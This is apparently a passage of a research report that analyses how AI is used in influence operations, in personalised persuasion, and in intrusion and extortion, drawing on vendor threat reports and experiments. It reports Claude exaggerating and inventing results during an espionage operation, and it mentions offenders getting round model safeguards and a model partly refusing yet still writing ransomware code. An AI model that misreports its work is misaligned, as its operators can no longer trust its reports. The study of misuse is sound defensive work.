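An influence operation is a covert, coordinated attempt to change what an audience believes or does. A fraudster needs particular people to send money, but a propagandist can succeed by influencing many people slightly without knowing who any of them are. This makes influence operations a hard case for the shift claim. In experiments, tailored messages have persuaded people only slightly better than generic ones, if at all.

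### What an operation has to know

Operators have to write in their readers' language. They also have to know enough about local politics and culture to choose a subject people care about and sound like a local. To tailor a message to one reader, they also need to know what that reader thinks.

Language models make it easy to write in the audience's language. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how operators in Russia promoted a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. They had ChatGPT write comments in English and told it to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. The articles on the institute's own website did not come from OpenAI's models and were clumsier. One called a German government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, after the colours of its parties, and "svetofor" is Russian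 for "traffic light".

Models can also help with local politics, because newspapers cover it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators who wanted Americans to blame data centres for expensive electricity. They used a story from a regional newspaper to ask ChatGPT for comments and comic strips about one grid operator's capacity auctions, a subject few foreigners would have thought of by themselves. Influence operators have to learn such things only once for the whole audience, so the work per reader is tiny even if a person does the research. The work grows with every extra reader only when they have to learn individual readers' views, so the shift claim matters most there.

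### From comments to front organisations

The first AI-assisted operations to become public mostly produced text in bulk. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign, experimented with AI for its fake news sites, but according to CyberScoop, Meta's analysts saw little sign that real users were spreading them. OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, covered five campaigns that had mainly used its models to write and translate comments and articles, and none had found much of a real audience.

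A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) still included comment spam, apparently from the Philippines. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes the return of a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company. The operation targeted Africa and the UK and also made videos with other companies' AI tools.

The operations that OpenAI described in 2026 are easier to compare because OpenAI rated many of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays on one platform, to 6. An operation can reach 4 by getting its material into mainstream media. The table combines cases from the two reports above with others from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026).

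| Operation and month of report | Main use of AI | Route to readers | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign for a Russian "cult leader" under arrest in Argentina, February | Articles and comments | Fake news pages on Facebook and some regional news sites | Low 4 |
| Commentary on African politics, February | Long articles and social media posts | News sites that published a non-existent academic | Low 4 |
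| Rybar, a Russian network, February | Batches of posts in several languages | Existing accounts, some with very large followings | High 3 |
| Chinese campaign on technology and tariffs, June | Short comments and cartoons | Fake accounts on X | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, August | Promotional posts and replies | Small official accounts, and Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |
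| Invented journalists from Iran, October | Improving articles and pitches to editors | About a dozen online publications | 4 |
| Social Research Center in Latin America, October | Fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings | A front organisation with real local staff | 5 |

The ratings depend mostly on how the material reached readers. Operations that posted comments from fake accounts scored lowest, and operations scored 4 or more when publications with existing readers carried their material. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles under seven invented names, and that one of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

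The scale measures how far material spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind. The Argentinian campaign scored a 4 because a few news sites published its articles, although its typical Facebook post drew fewer than ten reactions. The Iranian articles also drew little response on social media.

OpenAI gave its highest rating to the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Russian operators apparently controlled it, but its local employees did not seem to know this and wrote most of what it published. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) describes one of the operation's fake recordings, which appeared during protests in Bolivia in May. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz.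 The government had to deny this publicly.

This operation benefited from knowing its audience. The recording worked because it suited that city in that month, but it was the same recording for everyone in La Paz. The Biden robocall likewise relied on a voice that all its listeners knew. OpenAI concluded that both operations in its October report closely resembled complex operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. The more successful operations had better front organisations than the early comment spammers, but there is little sign that they tailored messages to individual readers.

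OpenAI's reports are a limited sample because the company sees only how people use its own models and chooses which cases to publish. They would not include an operator who profiles readers with an openly available model on a private computer.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared an influence operation before and after it began using AI. DCWeekly was a Russian-backed website that posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists. Until September 2023 it copied articles almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. On 20 September it started using AI to rewrite articles. One of these still contained a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it, which helped the researchers date the change. They collected 22,889 articles from April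 to November.

Daily output rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so the researchers compared the AI period with the busier months before that to avoid exaggerating the increase.

They also found a wider range of topics. They used a statistical model that divides each article among 28 topics, and measured how evenly it did so with entropy:

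H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

Here, p₁ is the share of the article that belongs to the first topic, and so on. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. It measures how mixed the average article is, so it is only an indirect measure of the site's range. A site that published 28 articles, each entirely on a different topic, would score zero. But the site also began to draw on a broader set of sources, including Fox News, which supports the conclusion that its range grew.

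Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after it. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) had already found AI-written propaganda to be about as persuasive as propaganda written by people.

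AI cannot have saved the site much writing, since copying articles already took almost no effort. It probably helped mainly by letting the site use sources that didn't share its views. Instructions that the model accidentally left in some articles show that the operators had asked it to be cynical about NATO and the American government, or to favour Republicans, so they could take a neutral story and add the slant. They were adapting articles to an audience, but with one version for all the site's readers.

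The rewritten articles mostly served to make the site look genuine. The operation's purpose was to spread about a dozen invented stories. One was that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

AI may not explain all of these changes. The operators might have hired more people that September, for example. The Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 also changed the news, although the site's coverage of guns and crime grew even after the researchers allowed for articles about Israel and Ukraine.

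### Do operations study individuals?

Some influence operations do use knowledge of their audience, but mainly to silence or recruit people. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. According to these reports, officers profiled dissidents, provoked them into arguments and reported their replies to the platform, and created dozens of accounts that imitated theirs. They also spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a living dissident.

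This requires knowledge of the target, because the aim is to affect one person. The user also mentioned AI systems for profiling targets, monitoring them and writing posts. OpenAI found online activity that matched some of the harassment, but it could not confirm how the officers had used AI. Someone who reports to superiors also has a reason to exaggerate.

AI did not create this interest in individuals. The false news of Jie's death spread in August 2023, and earlier that year American prosecutors had accused Chinese officers of harassing dissidents abroad. The user wrote of 300 operators in one province alone. A government that can assign hundreds of people to such work does not have to wait until researching individuals takes less labor.

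OpenAI's February report also covers accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to draft emails offering American officials and policy analysts well-paid consulting work. One user uploaded screenshots of a person's LinkedIn profile so that ChatGPT could mention their background. This is a documented case of AI tailoring a message to an individual, but the emails looked like an attempt to recruit informants rather than to change opinions. There was no evidence that anyone replied.

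The best-known evidence of plans to tailor propaganda comes from leaked documents belonging to GoLaxy, a Chinese company. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University said the documents described a system that would profile people, including members of the US Congress, and use AI personas to send them tailored messages. GoLaxy denied building such a system. The documents are evidence of what the company wanted to build or sell, but not of how many people received tailored messages or whether the messages changed any minds. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), Eib, who leads investigations at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, says generative AI has lowered costs enough for many more firms to offer such services.

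An operation could also tailor its messages during a conversation, using facts the reader supplies, as romance scams do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) says that political campaigns and covert operations "reportedly" use AI to hold such conversations. The nearest example in OpenAI's 2026 reports is the Burke Institute, which answered real people's posts on the publishing platform Substack. Its replies usually asked the person to follow the institute, and writing them required no information beyond the post itself.

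By late 2026, propagandists routinely used AI to write and translate their material. There was at most one documented case of them using it to tailor opinion messages to individual readers.

### How much personalisation adds

Hackenburg and Margetts tested personalisation in 2024 with 8,587 people. Some read political messages that GPT-4 had tailored to their demographic and political details, while others read generic messages. The personalised messages raised support for a policy by 4.83 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference that could have been due to chance.

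*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 76,977 UK adults. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. Some models received the person's initial rating and their explanation of it. The researchers trained others on conversations labelled with people's views and nine other details, such as age and party, or used these details to select the most promising reply.

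Personalisation made the models 0.43 points more persuasive on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method of personalisation added more than one point in any of the experiments, and several other changes had larger effects.

| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 points |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 1.59 points |
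| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 points |

The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation increased the effect by only about 5%. In the Braunschweig phishing trial, automatic tailoring raised the click rate by about three-quarters on the fairer comparison. The contrast suggests that tailoring helps fraudsters much more than propagandists, although clicks and opinions are different outcomes.

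Tailoring is hard to justify when it gains little, even if research is cheap. Suppose an operator has 3 cents, roughly what it cost to tailor one email in that trial, and another generic conversation costs the same. Tailoring an existing conversation would gain 0.43 points of agreement, while talking to someone new would gain about 9.4 points. The operator should therefore tailor only after running out of people willing to talk.

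These experiments may underestimate the effect of tailoring for two reasons. First, a model without personal data can still tailor its replies to what the person says, so tailoring could explain part of the advantage of conversation over a fixed message, although conversations also contain more information. Second, the participants had agreed to take part and were being paid, so the researchers could not measure whether a personalised opening makes people more willing to listen. Phishing suggests that tailoring might help most at this stage, since a click is a decision to pay attention.

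Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues provide some evidence on what makes a conversation persuasive. In 2026 they compared AI with human persuaders, including world champion debaters, in 18,978 conversations. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. Its replies were also much longer, averaging 294 words to the debaters' 54.

The researchers then made the AI write replies of human length at human speed. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. The restricted AI could still adapt its arguments to each person, so its earlier advantage probably came from the amount of information it supplied. Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, listening or their partner's values than on facts also did no better than those who relied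 on facts.

None of this evidence directly tests the effect of personal data, but it fits the earlier finding that personalisation adds little. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones, which helps propagandists because a model can invent many false claims about any subject without knowing anything about the reader.

### Reaching people

A persuasive message has no effect on people who never see it. Rybar's operators had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single request, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One post got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 from an account with 827 followers. That is a more than 2,600-fold difference in views between posts that took the same effort to write. Personalisation would have to be extraordinarily effective to matter as much as that difference in reach.

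One of the Chinese units apparently made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them received more than 300 shares or comments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note more generally that online material varies far more in exposure than in persuasiveness. Their results also suggest that one exposure is not enough for a lasting effect, since AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people they contacted again five to ten months later.

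Accounts with real followers are much harder to produce than text. Rybar's operators used ChatGPT to edit a plan that budgeted up to $600,000 a year for one project in Africa, and their proposals included local agents and large events. Such costs were high before AI too. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people during the 2016 American election and published almost 1,000 items a week. That is only two or three items per person, which suggests that writing was a small part of the work. A 2023 prediction that openly released language models would bring no wave of disinformation was based on the same reasoning.

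AI might eventually make distribution easier too. A group of AI agents could run thousands of accounts for months, giving each a personality and posting interesting material until real people followed them. The accounts could also reply to each other, which would make a fringe opinion look popular. Some operators are already moving in this direction. The Chinese team that wrote about electricity prices asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. According to OpenAI, the team also planned long-lived accounts with believable daily lives, and backups in case a platform closed them.

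Such accounts would not need to know much about their readers. Repeating a claim makes people more likely to believe it, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* considers how AI could reword one message many times for this purpose. As with reworded spam, the wording would vary from post to post without being tailored to the reader.

So far, AI-run accounts have not solved the distribution problem. OpenAI found no sign that the electricity campaign had spread beyond its own accounts, and fake accounts that follow each other add no real readers. In another Chinese campaign, against the politician who is now Japan's prime minister, platforms removed almost 200 accounts in the first few days, by the operators' own count. Platforms can also demand stronger proof of identity. But Axios reported in 2025 that three US government agencies had cut the offices that exchanged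 information about foreign operations with private companies, which could make networks of fake accounts harder to detect.

Cheaper distribution would not necessarily lead to more tailoring, because an operator who could reach another million people for almost nothing would have even less reason to spend money making each message half a point more persuasive. Tailoring would become worthwhile if attention were the scarce resource and personal messages were much better at getting it.

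## Computer intrusion and extortion: tailoring after access is gained

A blackmailer needs information about the victim, whereas propagandists gain little from knowing about individual readers. Someone who breaks into a computer may steal that information but have no practical way to find it among the files. A language model can read the files, so an extortionist can now break in first and research the victim afterwards.

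### Why ransomware is generic

Ransomware works on almost anyone because the owner knows what the locked files are worth, so the attacker doesn't need to know whether they are wedding photographs or a payroll. Criminals can also get ready-made tools for the ransom stage, so Carlini and colleagues consider ransomware a fairly cheap way to turn a break-in into money.

Encrypting files for ransom works badly on people who have backups or keep their files in the cloud. Gangs responded with double extortion, in which they also copy the files and threaten to publish them. They use simple rules to choose what to publish, and often threaten to release gigabytes of data that may or may not be sensitive.

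Breaking in takes the same effort whether the attacker then encrypts everything or reads it, so the only extra effort in tailored rather than generic extortion is the reading. In the 2020 invoice fraud, by contrast, breaking in was part of the work of tailoring, because the fraudster's accomplices had to get into a mailbox to learn about the unpaid bill. An extortionist can also combine generic and tailored extortion by encrypting everyone's files and blackmailing the few people whose files contain a secret.

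### What a model finds in stolen email

Carlini and colleagues tested how well models search this kind of material, using half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of the American energy company Enron. A standard tool that companies use to detect leaks found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, and over 95% of what it flagged was correct. Searching all the emails cost $1.50 with the standard tool and $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models. They calculate that the model is the better choice if a password is worth more than 40 cents.

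The emails are more than twenty years old, and people now email passwords much less often, so the comparison between the methods is more informative than the number of passwords found. The model's advantage grew when the researchers translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin. The standard tool found only 21 passwords in each language, less than a tenth of its English total, while the model's count changed by no more than 6%.

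A search for passwords is still generic, because a password is useful whoever owns it. To look for blackmail material, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all of each employee's emails and had it describe the people that employee wrote to. It correctly identified a trader who was having an affair with a colleague, which it inferred from many messages, including some with his wife about groceries and some with the colleague about secret meetings.

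Searching everyone's email this way would cost several thousand dollars, and no other model the researchers tried could find the affair reliably. If the search cost $3,000 and turned up one usable secret, a blackmailer would have to expect more than $3,000 from that person. But the price of a given level of ability had already fallen quickly. GPT-4o mini was better at finding the passwords than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth as much. A similar fall would bring the cost of the secret down to $30. However, the affair is only one example, so it doesn't show how often such searches would succeed, and the model's mistakes would also hurt an attacker who trusted it.

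The value of a search depends heavily on where the files come from. The researchers ran a model over a million random images from the web, at about a cent each, and found 12 that contained sensitive financial information, or about $800 per find. They also gave a model 540 photos that one of them had taken on a phone in 2024. It worked out family members' identities, birth dates and addresses, and found medical information on a scanned invoice. At a cent per image, that search would cost about $5. A phone or laptop holds far more private information than a random sample of the web, so being able to search files cheaply helps someone who already has access much more than someone who doesn't.

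### A prototype that writes its own ransom notes

In the laboratory prototype from *Ransomware 3.0*, a model searches a computer, picks out valuable files, chooses what to do with them and writes the ransom note. The researchers tested it on simulations of a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, each with ten sensitive files planted among harmless ones. Two openly available models identified 63% and 69% of the sensitive files on average.

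They did much worse on the controller, with 38% and 48%. Personal documents look sensitive on any computer, but whether a configuration file matters depends on what the machine does. This fits Uzun's view that attacks on industrial systems require deep knowledge of the site.

The larger model often refused to extract the contents of sensitive files, and on the company server this step succeeded as rarely as one time in ten. In one run that the paper describes, the model refused to open the files but still wrote the code that encrypted them. The attack went ahead, but because the model's safeguards had kept it from reading the files, the ransom note was generic and contained nothing personal.

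A complete run cost $0.70 at GPT-5's prices, but it used only about 23,000 tokens, or roughly 17,000 words, so the model cannot have read much. Reading a real company's email would cost far more, as the Enron experiment shows. The prototype also started with access to the computer and stopped before any negotiation, so the $0.70 leaves out what may be the most expensive parts of the crime.

### Extortion and espionage in practice

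A criminal had already done something similar to real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, the criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in an operation that potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month. They included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, without encrypting anything.

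The criminal needed little prior knowledge to choose victims. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, and the criminal targeted the vulnerable ones it found. Claude tailored the extortion to each victim after the theft. It analysed the victim's finances to suggest a ransom, then wrote a note that cited exact financial figures, the number of employees and the regulations of the victim's industry. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. In Anthropic's reconstruction of one plan, the options included selling an organisation's donor list and extorting the largest donors individually.

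This is the clearest documented case of a generic break-in followed by a tailored demand. Anthropic did not say whether anyone paid, so we can't tell whether the tailored demands worked better than a simple threat to publish everything.

It is also unclear how much of the work AI did. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". That November, Anthropic wrote that people had been "very much in the loop" and directing the operation.

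The November statement comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes a different operation. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

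The operators chose every target, so people supplied much of the target-specific knowledge. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check what it told them.

The 2026 cases are larger. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several groups that Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for data theft and extortion. One group broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian-speaking criminal stole 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The same person later attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, using one method with small changes for each.

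| Operation | Organisations | AI's share of the work | How the attackers chose victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, reported in August 2025 | At least 17 potentially affected | Unclear | Mostly by scanning for weak systems |
| Chinese espionage, September 2025 | About 30 targeted, a handful breached | 80% to 90% of tactical work | Operators picked each one |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, 2026 | About 200 customers of one provider | Nearly all | Through a supplier they shared |
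| Attacks on AI companies, 2026 | About 30 in four days | No figure, but partly automated | For their access to AI models |
| Russian espionage, 2026 | More than 20 targeted | No figure, but largely automated | Mostly for military and diplomatic information |

The extortion in the 2026 cases seems less tailored than in the August 2025 case. The ShinyHunters groups typically told a software provider that they would leak or sell its data and its customers' data unless it paid. They had little reason to be more specific, since an airline with the records of tens of millions of passengers, for example, would understand the threat without a personalised note. Reading stolen files helps an extortionist most when their value isn't obvious, which is more likely with a private person's laptop than with a customer database.

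All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model and sees only what people do with that model. The 80% to 90% estimate may therefore leave out work that the attackers did by hand or with other software. The share of work done by AI is also a poor measure of uplift. Choosing a ministry to spy on takes a few minutes but may matter more than thousands of automated requests, and a skilled team might have carried out the same attack without AI, though more slowly.

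### How common are these cases?

Most offenders Anthropic catches use AI in less dramatic ways. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, which requires adapting to that particular network.

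The share of accounts the company rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Offenders also used Claude more for tasks that imply they were already inside a network, such as listing its user accounts. Better detection may explain part of the rise. The researchers picked accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages don't describe all criminals who use Claude, let alone those who use other models.

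By late 2026, offenders had used AI inside victims' networks in several documented cases, but there is little evidence that tailored extortion was routine. The dates of the first cases also provide little support for the ordering claim. The August 2025 report that described the tailored ransom notes also covered a criminal who sold AI-generated ransomware, so the tailored attack and its generic counterpart became public at the same time.

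### Technical knowledge without a target

An attacker first has to get in, and one way is to find a flaw in the victim's software. This takes a lot of technical knowledge but hardly any target-specific knowledge, since a flaw in a popular program is the same on every computer that runs it. The ordering claim compares attacks that need similar amounts of technical knowledge, so it doesn't clearly predict how finding flaws should rank against, say, writing scam emails.

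AI became good at finding software flaws early because models learn technical knowledge in training, and a computer can often check whether an attack works without waiting for a victim to respond, as a fraudster must. Attackers can also tolerate mistakes. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of attempted attacks fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value.

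In a 2025 test, people still had to do the checking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet examined 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, and reported flaws in 54. The researchers confirmed 19 of these by hand, including three of high severity. The search cost $270, or $90 for each high-severity flaw, which they thought was too much for software with so few users.

A Chinese-speaking group described in Anthropic's 2026 report, which included two undergraduates, had automated the checking as well. Its system analyzed the software of network equipment, wrote code to attack suspected flaws, tested the code on laboratory copies and revised it until it worked. One such process found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

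Models also make it harder to separate technical knowledge from target-specific knowledge. Every company's network is arranged differently, and an intruder used to have to learn how each one worked. In the ShinyHunters cases, operators often gave Claude a general goal and let it work out the details, without necessarily understanding the network themselves. In an earlier experiment, Carlini and colleagues had Claude alter five different kinds of web server so that each would record its users' passwords. Claude found the right part of the code in all five, although it failed to restart one of them. Such an attack is tailored to each victim even if the attacker knows nothing about any of them. The ordering claim therefore has to specify whether it refers to the knowledge the attack requires or the knowledge the attacker must have.

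### 100,000 flaws, few of them exploited

If ability led directly to misuse, the number of flaws criminals exploit should have risen about as fast as the number people find. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 13 November 2026 the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 software flaws published that year. A different count the next morning was 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The company estimated that attackers consistently exploit about 1.4% of flaws.

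More flaws are exploited when the number published grows, even if the share exploited stays the same. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of the year. If the share was still 1.4% in November, the number exploited that year had reached about 1,400, and the monthly rate since June was more than double that of the first half. This estimate is rough because the 1.4% is rounded. It also compares flaws first exploited in a period with flaws published in the same period, and many of the exploited flaws were published earlier.

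The share also varied over a longer period. Garrity found that it peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023, and VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives 1.9% for the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws rose 10% over the previous six months, while the number published rose 45%.

Other counts also show exploitation growing more slowly than discovery. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports figures from Cisco's security researchers showing that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Microsoft's October update fixed 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had exploited one. *Google* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the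 monthly rate rose by about two-thirds.

Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, almost the same share as for flaws in general. He concludes that the danger from AI flaw-finding has been real but modest, and overhyped. One reason may be that many people who use AI to find flaws are trying to fix them. Another may be that mass attackers, as Allodi and colleagues found, tend to keep using an old exploit while it still earns money, so new flaws don't immediately change what they do.

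The gap could still close. Exploitation often starts months or years after a flaw becomes public, but the median delay fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Publication can also help attackers, because an AI can compare the old and repaired versions of a program to find the flaw. After an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust software, Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of publication and five more within a week. But attackers exploited only about 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in earlier years.

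These counts leave out flaws that attackers find and keep to themselves, as the Chinese-speaking group did. They also leave out break-ins that don't need a flaw. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen credentials, such as passwords and access keys. One operator collected keys by downloading 1.8 million Android apps and searching for any that developers had left inside. The search required no knowledge of any particular company, and the keys it found determined which companies the group broke into.

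## Other predictors of what arrives first

The criminal who searched 1.8 million Android apps for access keys did not need to know anything about the companies the keys belonged to. But a computer can also test a key within seconds, and thousands of useless keys do no harm as long as a few give access to something valuable. A forecaster could have predicted this crime from either of those facts without considering target-specific knowledge.

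### Six rivals

One rival to required knowledge as a predictor is how easily a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Developers can train models on coding problems that a computer grades automatically, which helped AI become good at finding software flaws early. A propagandist, by contrast, may never find out whether a post changed anyone's mind. If ease of checking decided the order, AI misuse for hacking would arrive before misuse for persuasion.

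Mistakes also matter less in some crimes than in others. A spammer loses almost nothing if one email in a hundred is nonsense, but someone who has spent a week preparing a call to a finance department can waste all that work by getting one name wrong. Hughes and colleagues found forum users reluctant to launch AI-written attacks without spending considerable time testing them. Tolerance of errors favours generic attacks, so predictions based on it usually match those of the ordering claim.

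Predictions based on the effort existing methods take are often the opposite of those based on the knowledge required, because AI saves little work where a free script already does the job and a great deal where offenders research each victim. For similar reasons, Hughes and colleagues think laboratory demonstrations are a poor guide to what criminals will adopt. They compare these demonstrations to Rowhammer, which corrupts a computer's memory by accessing neighbouring parts of it very rapidly. Researchers have studied Rowhammer closely, but criminals hardly use it.

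An offender who wants money also has to collect it. A thief with a stolen bank password needs a money mule, while an extortionist can tell the victim to pay in cryptocurrency. If ease of collection determined which misuse arrived first, crimes with easily collected proceeds would come earlier, even if they required more difficult deception.

Safeguards mainly delay misuse that appears harmful, and offenders can look for a less restricted model. Many forum users said DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had weaker safeguards than American ones. Others shared ways around the safeguards of models that run on a user's own computer, where the developer can't issue a fix. Hughes and colleagues note that these locally run models were slower and generally far less useful.

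Some offenders, such as stalkers and spy agencies, don't want money, so the break-even value of a target doesn't determine when they start.

### Knowledge as one barrier among several

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) combines several of these predictors by treating cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. It asks six questions about any new crime: what must exist before it can start, what keeps newcomers out, how it can grow, what slows its growth, why defenders fail to stop it, and what eventually limits its size.

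Their questions also apply to voice-clone fraud. Its preconditions include cloning software and recordings of people's voices. The barriers to entry include learning to use the software and finding out whose voice the victim would obey. One path to scale is a story about a secret deal that works on thousands of companies. The bottlenecks to growth then include having too few people who can play the lawyer on the phone or too few accounts to receive the money. Defence is weak wherever an employee can send millions without calling the chief executive back. The market is saturated once most finance departments have heard the story.

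In this example, target-specific knowledge is both a barrier to the first fraud and a bottleneck for later ones, because each new victim requires new facts. Technical knowledge is mainly a barrier, since someone who has learned to clone one voice can clone others. Practical skill can be a barrier or a bottleneck, and in biological misuse it may be a larger barrier than both kinds of knowledge.

The date of the first documented case of a misuse depends mainly on preconditions and barriers to entry, but the date when the misuse becomes routine also depends on whether the crime can grow. A predictor can therefore be accurate for only one of these dates.

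On the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers add that criminals cannot raise venture capital and must fund new methods from their profits. They compare this to running a tech startup "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". This constraint favours misuse that is cheap to try, except where a government is paying.

Anderson and colleagues say their approach may help predict which new crimes will succeed. But their list of questions doesn't predict when a crime will arrive, and having six stages makes it easy to explain afterward why a crime came early or late.

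### Five cases and seven predictors

The table gives rough scores to one form of AI misuse from each of the five areas: phishing, influence operations, scams, phone fraud and extortion. The knowledge score changes for romance baiting once the offender has made contact, and for extortion once the offender has broken in.

| | Mass phishing | Propaganda | Romance baiting | Voice-clone fraud | Extortion with stolen files |
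|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-specific knowledge | Low | Low | Low, then high | High | Low, then high |
| Tolerance of errors | High | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Ease of checking success | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | High for the break-in |
| Ease of collecting money | Low | Not needed | Medium | Medium | High |
| Cost without AI | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Suitable AI available | Late 2022 | Late 2022 | Late 2022 | About 2019 | 2025 |
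| Motives other than profit | Rare | Usual | Rare | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| **First documented case** | Soon after November 2022 | By September 2023 | By late 2024 | 2019 or 2020 | Reported August 2025 |
| **Routine use** | By 2025 | By 2026 | By 2025, as an aid | Unclear | Little sign of it |

The availability of suitable AI comes closest to predicting the order of the first cases. Voice-clone fraud followed commercial cloning software, three of the others followed chatbots, and tailored extortion followed coding agents. But this is nearly a truism, because nobody can misuse a tool before it exists. Availability doesn't help a forecaster who can't tell which tools are coming, or predict the order of the three misuses that chatbots made possible.

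The amount of target-specific knowledge a misuse requires doesn't predict which misuse appeared first, since voice-clone fraud requires the most and appeared first. It better predicts which misuses have become routine. Mass phishing and propaganda require the least and have both become routine, while voice-clone fraud may not have. But it doesn't explain why romance baiting has become routine and tailored extortion hasn't, because both have the same score for target-specific knowledge.

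Tolerance of errors predicts the order of arrival as well as required knowledge does, because both put the five cases in the same order. This overlap is expected, since someone who sends one message to everybody needs no facts about the recipients and loses little when the message fails. Five hand-scored cases are not enough to distinguish between predictors that are so closely correlated.

The remaining predictors do worse. Ease of checking and ease of collecting money would both put extortion first, but it came last. The cost of existing methods correctly puts voice-clone fraud early but wrongly puts extortion early too. Motive might explain the early use of AI in propaganda but not in phishing.

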